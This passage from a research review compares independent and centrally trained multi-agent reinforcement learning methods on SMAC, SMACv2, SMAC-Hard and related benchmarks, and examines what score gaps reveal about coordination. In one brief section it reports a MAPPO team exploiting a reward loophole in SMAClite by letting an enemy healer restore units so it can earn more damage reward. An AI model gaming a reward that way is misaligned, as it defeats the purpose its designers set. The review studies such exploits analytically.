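A local critic could be enough in SMAC because units have wide sight and see farther than they shoot. All the SMAC comparisons above use the standard sight range, so the evidence on sight comes from other tasks. Cardei and colleagues built a task-allocation game called STAT, in which every agent sees the full state and teams divide a set of jobs among themselves. In seven of its nine configurations, the average scores of IPPO and MAPPO were identical to two decimal places. This is probably because both critics received the same information, so the same random seeds produced the same training runs. Their foraging results also suggest that sight matters. With three agents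 and full sight, MAPPO scored 0.98 and IPPO 0.99, but with sight limited to two squares, MAPPO scored 0.87 and IPPO 0.79.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest a last explanation, that combat in SMAC lets agents turn a difficult simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones. For example, two Marines can focus fire without picking the same target at the same instant. One can start shooting, and the other can see that enemy's health fall and join in at the next step. The second Marine's choice then depends on something it can observe, and a step of poor focus fire does little harm.

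The evidence comes from a comparison with a stag hunt, a game in which hunters must act together to catch a large animal and a failed attempt by one hunter loses the team 2 points. IPPO and many of the value-decomposition methods failed at it, because a partner that is still exploring rarely joins in and the penalty makes the attempt look bad. This problem is called relative overgeneralisation. SMAC's default reward has no such penalty, and any shot that does damage earns points immediately. IPPO's failure at the stag hunt shows that it can't handle relative overgeneralisation in general, and its success on hard SMAC maps suggests that they contain little of it. But the dense, penalty-free reward might explain that success just as well as the sequence of easier steps does, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

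### Where central training helped

In Papoudakis and colleagues' study, central training helped most on tasks where agents could see little of what they needed. In one of these tasks, Speaker-Listener, only the speaker knows which landmark the listener must reach. The speaker can't move but can send signals, and the two agents have to learn what the signals mean. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. The centrally trained MAPPO and MAA2C both scored −10.7, while their independent counterparts, IPPO and IA2C, scored −13.1 and −12.6.

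MAPPO's advantage here is partly that its results varied less, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.3 against IPPO's ±3.5. Papoudakis and colleagues mention a poor solution that scores about −17. Some IPPO runs may have ended near it while others did as well as MAPPO. Yu and colleagues also found IPPO slightly behind MAPPO in their version of the game. A centralised critic receives information about both the goal and the listener, so it can distinguish a bad signal from a bad move. The local critics cannot easily do this until the signals mean something.

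IPPO can nearly match MAPPO on MMM2, even though the armies on this map mix Marines, Marauders and healing units. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, IPPO won 87% of battles there, as often as QMIX and only four percentage points less than MAPPO. Papoudakis and colleagues reported a much weaker result for IPPO, with an average return of 11.4, compared with 17.8 for MAPPO and about 18.4 for both VDN and QMIX. In their experiments, these three centrally trained methods beat every independent one. IPPO's poor result was probably due to its settings, since Papoudakis and colleagues had tuned their algorithms on a different map, 3s5z, and Yu's version did well with a quarter as many training steps.

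Results on RWARE are harder to interpret because the two studies that compared IPPO and MAPPO on it disagree. Each robot sees only the 3-by-3 area around itself, and the aisles are narrow enough for robots to block one another. Both studies used five runs and 40 million steps. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned their algorithms on the smallest warehouse with four robots, whereas Cardei and colleagues used the same software's default settings. The table gives the average number of deliveries per episode.

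| Warehouse | IPPO, tuned | MAPPO, tuned | IPPO, default | MAPPO, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, two robots | 20.22 | 21.16 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Tiny, four robots | 31.82 | 49.42 | 18.53 | 4.70 |
| Small, four robots | 19.78 | 27.00 | 2.71 | 0.12 |

With tuned settings, MAPPO clearly outperformed the independent IPPO in both four-robot warehouses, but its lead with two robots was not statistically significant. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute this to robots blocking each other in the aisles, which happens often with four robots and rarely with two. The difference between the A2C versions was smaller. In the Tiny warehouse with four robots, MAA2C made 32.5 deliveries and IA2C made 26.3. The choice between PPO and A2C could matter more than whether the critic is centralized, since IPPO made almost twice as many deliveries as the centrally trained MAA2C in the Small warehouse.

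With default settings, the order reverses in the four-robot warehouses. The gap is uncertain in the Tiny warehouse, where the confidence intervals overlap, but they don't overlap in the Small one. Still, these runs are weak evidence of what independent learners can do, because IPPO made only 2.71 deliveries, compared with 19.78 when tuned, and MAPPO had barely learned the task. MAPPO's robots chose to do nothing on 19% of their turns, with a confidence interval of ±53 points, which is about as wide as it would be if the robots in one run stood almost entirely still and those in the other four almost never did. The comparison therefore mostly shows which method does better with settings that suit neither, and the tuned runs are better evidence about the centralised critic.

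### Conditions for a match

Independent learners most clearly match centrally trained ones when each agent can see the information its choice depends on, as in STAT. Most SMAC maps are close enough to this that the difference is small.

When agents do have private information, the benefit of a centralised critic seems to grow with team size. The best evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have to give each other hints. Yu and colleagues trained agents for up to 10 billion steps and gave MAPPO's critic each player's own cards as well.

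| Players | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.00 | 23.89 |
| 3 | 23.25 | 23.77 |
| 4 | 22.52 | 23.57 |
| 5 | 20.75 | 23.04 |

Hidden information alone is not enough to make independent learners fall behind. In two-player Hanabi, IPPO learned to exchange hints as well as MAPPO did, even though each IPPO critic, unlike MAPPO's, couldn't see its own player's cards. With five players, IPPO scored 2.3 points lower than MAPPO. MAPPO's lead in the four-robot warehouses and on 27m_vs_30m also fits the pattern that independent learners fall behind when information is hidden and there are more agents. Most other SMAC maps, including 5m_vs_6m, have too few agents or too little hidden information to test this.

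Penalties for failed attempts at teamwork affect whether agents succeed, but they don't necessarily create a gap between independent and centralized training. In the climbing game, where such penalties make coordination difficult, IPPO and MAPPO both got stuck at a reward of 7.

Whether independent learners match centrally trained ones also depends on the algorithm. IPPO with shared parameters and careful settings keeps up with MAPPO on SMAC, but IQL and IA2C often fall behind the best methods, so we shouldn't expect IPPO's result to hold for independent learners in general. But centrally trained learners can also fall behind. In Papoudakis and colleagues' study, the centrally trained MAA2C earned a return of 9.0 on SMAC's corridor map, half of what the independent IA2C earned.

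## What can be inferred from the gap between independent and centralised learners?

IPPO and MAPPO differ only in what the critic receives. If everything else is equal, the gap between their scores on a map measures how much the extra information given to MAPPO's critic helped the agents learn there. The gap does not show whether the map requires coordination, because a tie and a lead for MAPPO each have several possible causes.

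| Result | Possible explanations | Evidence that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Both score high | The task needs no teamwork; agents can learn the teamwork separately; agents follow a memorised plan | Replace one agent with a random one; hide the agents' observations |
| Both score low | Both methods fall into the same trap; agents lack a basic skill; training was too short; no team could score higher | Train a central controller on a small version; train for longer; find any program that scores well |
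| Central training ahead | The critic's extra information helps; the central method had better settings; chance | Repeat with full sight; tune both methods equally; add training runs |
| Independent training ahead | The central critic's estimates are noisy or misleading; the independent method had better settings; chance | Change only the critic's input; tune both methods equally; add training runs |

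### When both score high

Even if independent and centralised learners both reach the top score, a task may still require coordination. The penalty game, which Papoudakis and colleagues included in their comparison, is an example. Two agents simultaneously choose one of three actions each, and both receive the payoff for that pair of actions.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
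| **Action 1** | k | 0 | 10 |
| **Action 2** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Action 3** | 10 | 0 | k |

The payoff k is either zero or a penalty. When k is zero, the agents can earn 10 only if one picks action 1 and the other picks action 3, so a good score depends entirely on compatible choices. A team can earn at most 250 over the 25 plays in an episode, and all nine algorithms reached that score. The independent learners matched the centrally trained ones because they had learned to coordinate.

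In a larger task, researchers can check whether teamwork contributes to a high score by replacing a teammate. Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, did this with two predators that chase two prey on a grid. They compared the pair's captures per step, $C(1,2)$, with what each predator achieved beside a partner that moved at random, $r$:

$$\left[C(1,2) - C(r,r)\right] - \left[C(1,r) - C(r,r)\right] - \left[C(r,2) - C(r,r)\right]$$

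Suppose two random predators make 0.02 captures per step, and a pair with one trained and one random predator makes 0.05. Training one predator therefore adds 0.03, so two trained predators that hunt independently should make about 0.08. If they make 0.10, the extra 0.02 comes from hunting together.

On a 5-by-5 grid, the trained predators were together at a capture more often than random ones in 20 of 24 combinations of training methods and physical limits. But the pair achieved more than the sum of its members' individual contributions in only two of them. Two predators that each chase the nearest prey would produce this pattern. One predator could catch prey alone in this game, so teamwork was optional and a good capture rate was only weak evidence of it.

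### When both score low

In the penalty game, all nine algorithms tie at the top when k = 0 and near the bottom when k = −100. With k = −100, an agent facing a random partner earns on average −30 from action 1 or action 3, and 0.67 from action 2. Both agents therefore settle on action 2, which earns 2 per play, and all nine algorithms end up at about 50 out of 250. Penalties of 25, 50 and 75 have the same effect, because action 2 has the best average against a random partner whenever the penalty exceeds 8. Someone who saw only the algorithms' scores relative to each other could not tell the games with k = 0 and k = −100 apart.

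In the climbing game, where IPPO and MAPPO both scored 175 out of 275, the other algorithms' results look similar on average but differ underneath:

| Algorithm | Reported score | Runs that found the best pair |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 195 ± 67.8 | 2 of 5 |
| COMA | 185 ± 49.0 | 1 of 5 |
| VDN | 175 ± 54.8 | 1 of 5 |
| QMIX | 175 ± 54.8 | 1 of 5 |
| IA2C, IPPO, MAA2C, MAPPO | 175 ± 0 | none |
| MADDPG | 170 ± 10 | none |

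The last column is a reconstruction. It assumes that each trained team repeated one pair of actions for the whole episode, so a run could score only 275, 175, 150, 125, zero or a large negative number. Papoudakis and colleagues label the ± figures as 95% confidence intervals, but here they match standard deviations exactly, and only one set of five scores fits each row. For IQL, that set is 275, 275, 175, 125 and 125. QMIX has the same average as MAPPO, but one QMIX team found the best pair of actions and two scored lower than every MAPPO team.

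In these games, the payoff table shows the best possible score. SMAC has no such table, so if independent and centralised learners both win 10% of battles, they may have settled on the same poor joint strategy, their units may never have learned to shoot properly, or no team may be able to win much more often. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) defines a coordination failure as one caused by incompatible choices rather than by one agent's inability to act well alone. It acknowledges that total reward can't distinguish the two.

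Their method looks for disagreement between agents' estimates of future reward. Agents trained on one shared reward should make roughly the same estimate in the same situation, so if one expects 100 and its partner expects 20, the pair may be about to miscoordinate. In most of their experiments, starting positions with such a gap led to more failures than positions found by random or genetic search alone. But the method would probably miss the failure in the penalty game. Two agents that have settled on action 2 both expect 2 per play, so their estimates agree even though they could get 10.

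A more direct check is to find a team that does better under the same conditions. For example, the programs that Zhang and colleagues' coding agent wrote for SMAC won games on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where QMIX nearly always lost. The map is therefore winnable, which points to a failure of learning.

### The central controller as a yardstick

For small tasks, a fully central controller can play the same role. It sees every agent's observations and picks every agent's action, so it could copy any team of separate agents by working out what each would do. The best central policy therefore scores at least as much as the best decentralised one:

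$$\max_{\text{central policies}} J \;\ge\; \max_{\text{decentralised policies}} J,$$

where $J$ is the expected return. For the central controller, the climbing game is a single choice among nine options, and the one that pays 11 looks best as soon as the controller has tried each of them. Lyu and colleagues ran it alongside two methods with separate actors, one with local critics and one with a centralised critic. Over 50 runs of each, both of the latter settled on a poor pair of actions, while the central controller always found the best one. A central critic during training is thus a much weaker aid than central control during play.

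De Kock and colleagues extended the test by training IPPO and a fully central PPO controller on the climbing game and its many-player version. The central controller solved both games. They varied the many-player version from two to seven agents and from two to eight actions each, with training budgets from one million to 200 million steps. The central controller's advantage grew with the budget, which makes sense because the largest game has 8⁷, or about 2.1 million, joint actions, more than twice as many as the controller can try in a million steps.

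The advantage disappeared on standard benchmarks. De Kock and colleagues trained both methods for 50 million steps on three foraging maps, three RWARE warehouses and three battles in SMAX, a fast simulator modelled on SMAC. The central controller was competitive on foraging but learned slowly on RWARE and SMAX. De Kock and colleagues attribute the slow learning to the growth of the joint action space and conclude that central controllers work only in small settings.

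That explanation fits SMAX well. A battle such as 5m_vs_6m has about 249,000 joint actions by SMAC's count. If the controller's network has one output per joint action and 128 units in the layer before it, the last layer alone needs about 32 million weights, compared with 1,536 for one IPPO actor. The explanation fits RWARE less well, because four robots with five actions each have 625 joint actions, fewer than the 1,296 of four foragers with six actions each. De Kock and colleagues report high memory use on both RWARE and SMAX, but in their plots peak memory on RWARE is in much the same range as on foraging, while on SMAX it runs into the thousands. Another possible explanation for RWARE is the amount of experience, since a network shared by four robots gets four training examples from each step and a central controller gets one.

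An experiment compares the policies that each method found within its training budget, and these can be far from the best possible policies, which the inequality compares. Atif and colleagues trained two predators with one table of values for joint actions, and had both take the joint action that the table rated best. On the 5-by-5 grid, with faster prey and unlimited stamina, they caught the prey in 23.7 steps, compared with 40.8 for a version in which each predator averaged over its partner's possible actions. On an 8-by-8 grid, they were 6 to 15% slower than that version. The larger grid has 11.3 million states with 25 joint actions each, or about 280 million table entries, and training lasted at most 40 million steps. In most of the situations they met, the predators had never tried the joint action they rated best.

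A central controller can also achieve scores that separate agents can't. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a central policy may depend on information that individual agents can't access when they act. In Lyu and colleagues' guessing game, an extreme case, each of two agents sees a private coin flip and must name the other's. The team earns 10 if both are right, loses 10 if both are wrong, and gets nothing otherwise. A central controller sees both coins and always earns 10. Separate agents average zero whatever they do, so no training method could close the gap. A central controller's lead is therefore evidence of a learning failure only where each agent can see everything it needs, as in the climbing game.

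### When one training method is ahead

The clearest evidence on central training comes from pairs of algorithms that differ only in the critic, such as IA2C and its centrally trained counterpart MAA2C. Across Papoudakis and colleagues' 25 tasks, MAA2C scored higher than IA2C on 11, the same on nine and lower on five. In some of the tasks where MAA2C scored higher, such as the four-robot warehouses, agents see little of what they need.

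But four of the 11 leads came on tasks where every agent already sees the full state. In one of these, where agents have to cover landmarks without colliding, MAA2C scored −129.9 and IA2C −134.4, with reported spreads of less than two points. The central critic had no extra information there, so the gap must come from something else, such as the form of the critic's input, or from chance. Fully observable tasks therefore show how large a gap can appear when the central critic has no information advantage.

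Independent training can also outperform centralised training for a real reason. In Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem, two agents stand before two doors, one of which hides a tiger. They can open a door or listen for the tiger, which carries a small penalty and gives the right answer 85% of the time. The reward is 20 if they open the safe door together, −50 if they open the tiger's door together, and −100 if they open different doors. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the agents with a centralised critic stopped listening and opened a door they had settled on in advance, which averages −15. The agents with local critics did better, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to the noisier updates that a central critic produces. A partner whose policy keeps shifting is less likely to open the same door, so the agents underestimate the value of a plan that relies on agreement.

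The effect went in the same direction in Capture Target, where agents must catch a moving target simultaneously. When the grid grew from 6 by 6 to 12 by 12, the method with the central critic fell well behind. This comparison is useful evidence because the rules stay the same while the amount that a central critic has to average over changes.

Other reports of independent learners outperforming centralised ones are harder to interpret. In *TABX* (2026), a fast battle simulator, IPPO beat MAPPO in three scenarios, and the paper relates this to earlier findings that central critics can give misleading value estimates. That is plausible, but IPPO could also have won because its settings suited those scenarios better.

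### Settings, budgets and chance

Many published gaps are between algorithms that differ in more than centralised training. IQL and MAPPO, for instance, also differ in whether they learn action values or a policy, whether they reuse old experience, and usually how long they train, so a lead for MAPPO over IQL can't be credited to its centralised critic. Comparing IPPO with MAPPO, IA2C with MAA2C, or IQL with VDN removes most of these differences.

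Even closely matched independent and centralised learners may differ in an implementation detail that changes which does better. Atif and colleagues compared independent Q-learning with a centralised version on the 8-by-8 predator-prey grid. In the usual implementation, independent learners break ties between equally rated actions by taking the first in the list, while the centralised learner picks among them at random. With predators and prey of equal speed, the independent learners' games ended 5.5 steps sooner. When both methods broke ties at random, the centralised learners' games ended 5.6 steps sooner. Changing the tie-breaking rule reversed which method did better in four of the six settings.

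The tie-breaking rule mattered so much because most actions on the large grid were untried. Untried actions kept their starting value of zero, which was higher than the mostly negative rewards for known ones, so the agents constantly had to choose among tied actions. The first action in the list was a move to the right, and agents that all chose the first action moved together as if they had agreed to. These agents still beat opponents that moved at random, which is an ordinary check on learning. Such ties are rare in neural networks, so this fault may not affect SMAC, but the experiment shows that a consistent and statistically significant gap can come from a default setting.

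Tuning can bias a comparison in the same way, as MAPPO's very different results on the corridor map in two studies suggest. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned every algorithm on one task per environment. This is fairer than tuning only a favoured method, but it still disadvantages an algorithm whose best settings vary between maps.

When an algorithm succeeds in only some runs, the number of runs limits what anyone can conclude about it. If it finds the best joint action in one run out of five on average, five runs will all miss it 33% of the time, and ten runs will all miss it 11% of the time. IQL's 20-point lead over QMIX in the climbing game comes from a single run, since two of IQL's five teams found the best pair and one of QMIX's did.

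### Which maps get reported

The choice of maps can change a ranking even when every individual score is accurate. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) examined 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022. SMAC had 23 maps and no agreed subset, and papers typically reported results on only a few, so researchers could choose maps after seeing the results.

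To show the effect of map choice, Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original SMAC data, which contain five runs of each algorithm on 14 maps. On the full set, QMIX beat VDN, as Samvelyan and colleagues had reported. When they kept only six maps, two each from the easy, medium and hard groups, QMIX's lead disappeared and VDN appeared to learn faster. Both the number of maps and the spread of difficulty were normal for a paper at the time.

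Other reporting habits make published gaps hard to compare. A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty. QMIX's reported win rate on MMM2 varied widely between papers, and still varied after Gorsane and colleagues accounted for the SMAC version, training length and every other detail the papers mentioned. By 2021, the best methods won close to 100% of battles on most of the popular maps, which leaves little room for a gap.

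Gorsane and colleagues proposed a standard procedure of ten training runs, a fixed set of maps that the benchmark's designers choose, and equal computing budgets for tuning every baseline. Their default still gives on-policy methods ten times as many training steps as off-policy ones. This is reasonable when simulation takes little compute, but a comparison of IQL with MAPPO can follow the procedure and still mix the effect of centralised training with that of longer training. Atif and colleagues point out that the procedure also lacks a comparison with random play.

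In *How much can change in a year?*, Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023) added 29 papers from April to December 2022 to the earlier audit and found little improvement. QMIX's scores still varied a great deal between papers, and reporting of uncertainty had not improved. Independent learners were becoming rare as baselines, so many new papers no longer compared them with centralised learners. Researchers had, however, moved away from the easiest SMAC maps. Benchmark choice was still a problem in 2025, when Papadopoulos and colleagues found that many methods with leading results on SMAC and a football simulator fell behind older baselines on tasks without an opposing team.

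### The strongest inference, and a better design

A high score for independent learners is the most informative result. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, IPPO won 98% of battles on corridor, which proves that agents can learn to win there with critics that see only local observations. Better tuning of MAPPO couldn't change that. The result applies to agents that share a network, as these did, and it doesn't show whether the winning units were coordinating. A low score for independent learners proves much less, because better settings or more training might have raised it.

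A stronger experiment would vary the critic and the agents' sight separately on the same map. The gap between IPPO and MAPPO with full sight shows how much comes from causes other than hidden information, and any additional gap with limited sight is better evidence that the critic's extra information helps. Papoudakis and colleagues' foraging results allow a rough version:

| Map | MAPPO's lead, full sight | MAPPO's lead, two squares |
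|---|---|---|
| 8x8, two agents | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 10x10, three agents | 0.01 | 0.02 |

On the larger map, hidden information accounts for a lead of about 0.01 at most, which is smaller than the spread between runs. The lead on the 8-by-8 map is 0.07, but this is about as large as the reported spreads, ±0.05 for IPPO and ±0.06 for MAPPO. Both methods also scored the maximum of 1.00 on that map with full sight, so no gap could have appeared in that condition. Settling the question would take a map on which neither method reaches the maximum, at least ten runs for each of the four combinations of method and sight, and equal tuning for each.

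That design measures the value of central training. To learn whether the task needs teamwork, researchers would also have to test the trained agents with a random or inactive partner. They would have to record the agents' behaviour as well as their scores, since Cardei and colleagues found that agents with similar scores can work together in different ways. On small maps, comparing both methods with a central controller could then show how much reward they fail to earn.

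## Did the harder versions of SMAC remove the shortcuts?

On the original SMAC maps, each battle starts the same way and the enemy follows one fixed order, so a team can memorise its moves or learn a trick that works only against that enemy. Later versions remove these shortcuts. SMACv2 (2022) varies the armies and starting positions from battle to battle, and SMAC-Hard (2024) varies how the enemy fights. An add-on to SMACv2, the extended partial observability challenge, hides enemies from some of the agents so they have to depend on what their teammates see.

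### What SMACv2 changes

In SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues made three changes to the maps: random teams, random starting positions and realistic ranges.

Random teams stop agents from learning a fixed role for each identity number. On MMM2, for example, an agent commands the same unit in every battle, so it can learn what that unit should do without checking what it is. SMACv2 draws each unit at random from three types of one StarCraft race. A Protoss unit has a 45% chance of being a Stalker, 45% of being a Zealot and 10% of being a Colossus. If the draws are independent, a Protoss agent gets the same type in two successive battles 41.5% of the time, and every agent on a team of five does so in about 1.2% of cases. Terran teams mix Marines and Marauders with Medivacs, which heal teammates and can't attack. Zerg teams mix Zerglings and Hydralisks with Banelings, which blow themselves up. The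 enemy army has the same unit types as the friendly one, plus some extra units on the asymmetric maps.

Random starting positions stop agents from replaying memorised moves. In some battles, the friendly units start at random places on one side of the map and the enemies at the mirror-image places on the other. In the rest, the friendly units start in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals.

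In SMAC, every unit can see to a distance of nine and choose targets up to six away, even a close-range unit such as the Zealot, so one rule for when to attack can work for every unit type. SMACv2 uses each type's real sight and attack ranges from StarCraft II, but sets a minimum attack range of two because attacking was too hard for close-range units with their real ranges.

Ellis and colleagues also fixed an error that could reward a team when enemies healed. Agents have exploited a similar loophole in *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023), an open-source imitation of SMAC that rewards all damage, including damage to health that an enemy has regained. On its version of MMM2, a MAPPO team killed the enemy's healer last and sometimes held its fire so that the healer could restore the other units. The team's average return was 24.6, above the intended maximum of about 20.

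### Agents have to look

Randomisation in SMACv2 removed the memorisation shortcut. Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX, QPLEX, MAPPO, IPPO and an open-loop version of MAPPO on SMACv2 for 10 million steps, with three seeds each. The open-loop teams learned no good policy on any map, even where QMIX and MAPPO won often.

The open-loop test doesn't show how much agents have to observe. An open-loop agent in SMACv2 isn't told whether it controls a Marine or a Medivac, or where it is on the map, so it would struggle even if everything else about the battle were predictable. A stricter test would give each agent only the time step and its own unit type and position. Ellis and colleagues didn't run that test.

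SMACv2 removed its changes to SMAC one at a time from the five-unit maps and retrained MAPPO. Without random starting positions, MAPPO won close to 100% of battles. The maps also became easier when the armies varied less. Restoring SMAC's uniform sight and attack ranges made little difference, so most of the added difficulty comes from the random positions and teams.

MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically on SMACv2, which suggests that a central critic adds little there. QMIX clearly beat MAPPO on two Protoss maps and generally learned faster, although MAPPO was still improving on several of the larger maps when training stopped. The trained teams won roughly half their battles on symmetric maps and very few on asymmetric ones, particularly when 20 units faced 23.

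Ellis and colleagues also repeated their experiment in which they predicted QMIX's estimates of future reward with some of the observations hidden. Hiding everything but the time step raised the typical error by at most 7% of the average value on SMAC and by at least 12% on SMACv2. The table gives the results for the five-unit maps, as percentages of the average value.

| Map | Error, nothing hidden | Error, everything hidden | Rise, everything hidden | Rise, only teammates hidden | Rise, only enemies hidden |
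|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6.0 | 17.9 | 11.9 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Terran | 9.5 | 24.3 | 14.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Zerg | 15.7 | 33 | 17.6 | 4.4 | 7.4 |

The time step is much less useful for judging how a battle is going in SMACv2 than in SMAC. Information about teammates and information about enemies both help in judging this, which Ellis and colleagues take as a sign that methods have to attend to both.

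### Looking is not the same as relying on teammates

Randomisation can force an agent to use its own observations without making it depend on what its teammates see. Suppose Zealots approach a Stalker from the left in some episodes and from the right in others. The Stalker can't memorise the direction, but it can see the Zealots for itself. On the mirrored starts, an agent may not even need to see the enemies, since it can work out where they are if it sees its teammates' starting positions.

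In the value experiment, hiding enemies' health raised the error by about 2.2 points on all three maps, more than hiding any other single feature. Hiding teammates' health raised it by only 0.4 to 0.6 points, and hiding teammates' positions by 0.6 points or less. These increases are small partly because other features provide some of the same information. On the Protoss map, hiding teammates' health, shields and positions together raised the error by 2.2 points, more than the sum of the separate increases. The experiment also tested only estimates of reward, and an agent might still need to know exactly where a teammate is to choose its next move.

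A more direct test is to give agents all the information and see whether they win more. *AgentMixer* (2024) trained a version of MAPPO whose agents saw the full state while they fought, as well as during training. It did about as well on SMACv2 as ordinary MAPPO, and the paper concludes that global information is not important for learning on this benchmark. The result is good evidence that hidden information isn't what limits MAPPO's performance, but weaker evidence that the information is useless, because MAPPO may not have learned to use it.

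Memory matters somewhat more. When Ellis and colleagues replaced MAPPO's recurrent network with one that has no memory, MAPPO did significantly worse but still learned reasonable policies. They concluded that the main difficulty of SMACv2 is handling many kinds of battle rather than making up for a limited view.

SMACv2 also adds little relative overgeneralisation, in which agents settle for a safe but suboptimal joint action. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MRVF, a method designed to escape the poor solutions in which value-decomposition methods such as QMIX get stuck. On SMACv2, MRVF earned slightly more reward than QMIX but won about as many battles. The paper attributes this to SMACv2 inheriting SMAC's reward, which makes payoffs nearly monotonic. QMIX can already represent such payoffs, so a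 method that handles more complicated ones offers little advantage.

Noise is another way to make SMAC less predictable. Phan and colleagues built MessySMAC, which flips the sign of an agent's measurements with a set probability and makes the units take random steps before each battle. When an agent's reading is corrupted, a teammate may have the missing information, but the agent can also use its own earlier readings, so noise tests memory at least as much as teamwork.

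### The extended partial observability challenge

Ellis and colleagues recognised that SMACv2 on its own doesn't ensure meaningful partial observability. Their extended partial observability challenge adds it by controlling which agents can see each enemy:

1. The first agent to spot an enemy can see it as normal from then on. If several spot it at the same step, the game picks one of them at random.
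2. At that moment, the game makes one random draw for each of the other agents. With probability p, the agent will be able to see the enemy whenever it comes within sight range.
3. An agent that loses the draw can't see that enemy for the rest of the battle, even at close range.
4. If the agent that first spotted the enemy dies, the next agent to come within sight of it takes over that role, and the game repeats the draws for the others.

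Six agents fight five enemies, with one map for each race. At p = 1 each agent can see every enemy in its range, and at p = 0, the recommended setting, only one agent at a time can see each enemy. To focus fire on an enemy, the other agents have to infer where it is and whether to shoot it from the behaviour of the agent that can see it.

In early tests, the results for p = 0 and p = 1 barely differed because the available-actions mask still showed each agent which enemies were within shooting range, including those it wasn't supposed to see. An agent that put heavy weight on attacking would shoot hidden enemies as soon as they came into range. Ellis and colleagues removed the mask, so that attacking an enemy out of range wastes the step. They also added a sixth agent, because a team of five struggled too much with more basic skills against five enemies for the choice of target to matter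 much.

With these changes, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of the maps at p = 1 but struggled to reach even modest win rates at p = 0. Results at p = 0.5 were similar to those at p = 0. At p = 0.5, an average of 3.5 of the six agents can see each enemy, but all six can see it only 1 time in 32, so the whole team can seldom agree on a target by sight alone.

This is the best evidence from any version of SMAC that a team's score depends on information that is spread among its members. The gap measures how much a team loses without the missing information, but not how much of that loss good teamwork could recover. An agent that sees no enemies has nothing to aim at, and nobody has shown that a team without a communication channel could do well at p = 0. QMIX lost less than MAPPO, and Ellis and colleagues suggest this may be because QMIX makes better use of the global state in training.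 They didn't run IPPO on the challenge, so their results don't show whether IPPO still matches MAPPO when the information agents need is truly private.

### A predictable enemy

SMACv2 leaves another shortcut open, because its enemy follows the same script as SMAC's. The enemy units' only instruction is an order in the map file to advance to a certain point, usually where the friendly units start, and attack whatever they meet on the way. Samvelyan and colleagues described the enemy as the game's built-in AI, which uses handcrafted rules. But when Michalski and colleagues had agents act at random on MMM2, 2c_vs_64zg and corridor with a fixed random seed, the enemies behaved identically at every difficulty setting, and even after the AI player was removed from the game.

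*SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu et al., 2024) showed how agents exploit this order. If the enemies meet nobody, they reach their destination and get stuck there. Friendly units can hide at first, then kill the enemies one at a time. The paper reports that many trained teams win this way on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, a map where open-loop teams failed. A team can therefore need its observations to win and still rely on a weakness in the script. The weakness remains in SMACv2, where Ellis and colleagues saw enemies chase friendly units so readily that the team could lure them out of position.

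To measure how much agents depend on one style of enemy, Deng and colleagues trained QMIX and MAPPO on 10m_vs_11m for two million steps against two simple scripts, one in which the enemies shoot the closest Marine and one in which they shoot the weakest. Both methods won all or nearly all their battles against either script alone. When the game picked one of the two at random for each battle, QMIX's win rate fell to 36.9% and MAPPO's to 39.4%. The two scripts call for conflicting responses. A wounded Marine should retreat from enemies that shoot the closest target, but step forward as bait when they shoot the weakest, so that they waste time on a target that can keep away while its teammates attack. A team facing the mixture therefore has to adapt to the enemy rather than to its teammates, and each Marine can try to work out which script it faces on its own, by watching whom the enemies shoot.

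SMAC-Hard builds on this result. It lets researchers edit the enemy's script, chooses among several scripts at random, and gives the enemy the same interface as the agents so that two learning teams can fight each other. Deng and colleagues used language models to plan and write the scripts. They trained five methods for 10 million steps against the new enemies. In a "black-box" test, they trained agents against SMAC's default enemy for the same number of steps, then tested them against the new enemies without further training. The table gives win rates, in percent, against the new enemies on eight of the 23 maps.

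| Map | QMIX, trained on new enemies | MAPPO, trained on new enemies | QMIX, trained on default enemy | MAPPO, trained on default enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 99 | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 68 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| 2s3z | 41 | 87 | 5 | 12 |
| MMM2 | 28 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| corridor | 31 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 34 | 94 | 53 | 54 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 79 | 97 | 62 | 34 |

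Agents trained against the default enemy mostly failed against the new ones. MAPPO won no battles on 13 of the 23 maps, and QMIX won none on 12. Even if the new enemies are stronger, that can't fully explain the losses, because on 3m and 10m_vs_11m the same methods won most of their battles when they trained against those enemies. The agents had therefore learned behavior that was largely specific to one opponent.

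In the exceptions, the skills that survived a change of enemy were mostly ones that need little from teammates. Agents kept much of their ability on 3s_vs_5z, where Stalkers kite Zealots, which a unit can do largely by itself. QMIX even did better there after training on the default enemy than after training on the new ones. Deng and colleagues explain that careful kiting is the right response however the Zealots behave, and that a map with five Zealots forces agents to learn it properly. With only three Zealots, cruder attacks were enough against the default enemy, and win rates against the new ones were lower, at 34% for QMIX and 41% for MAPPO. On 2c_vs_64zg, another exception, QMIX's value estimates had hardly depended on the state of the friendly army.

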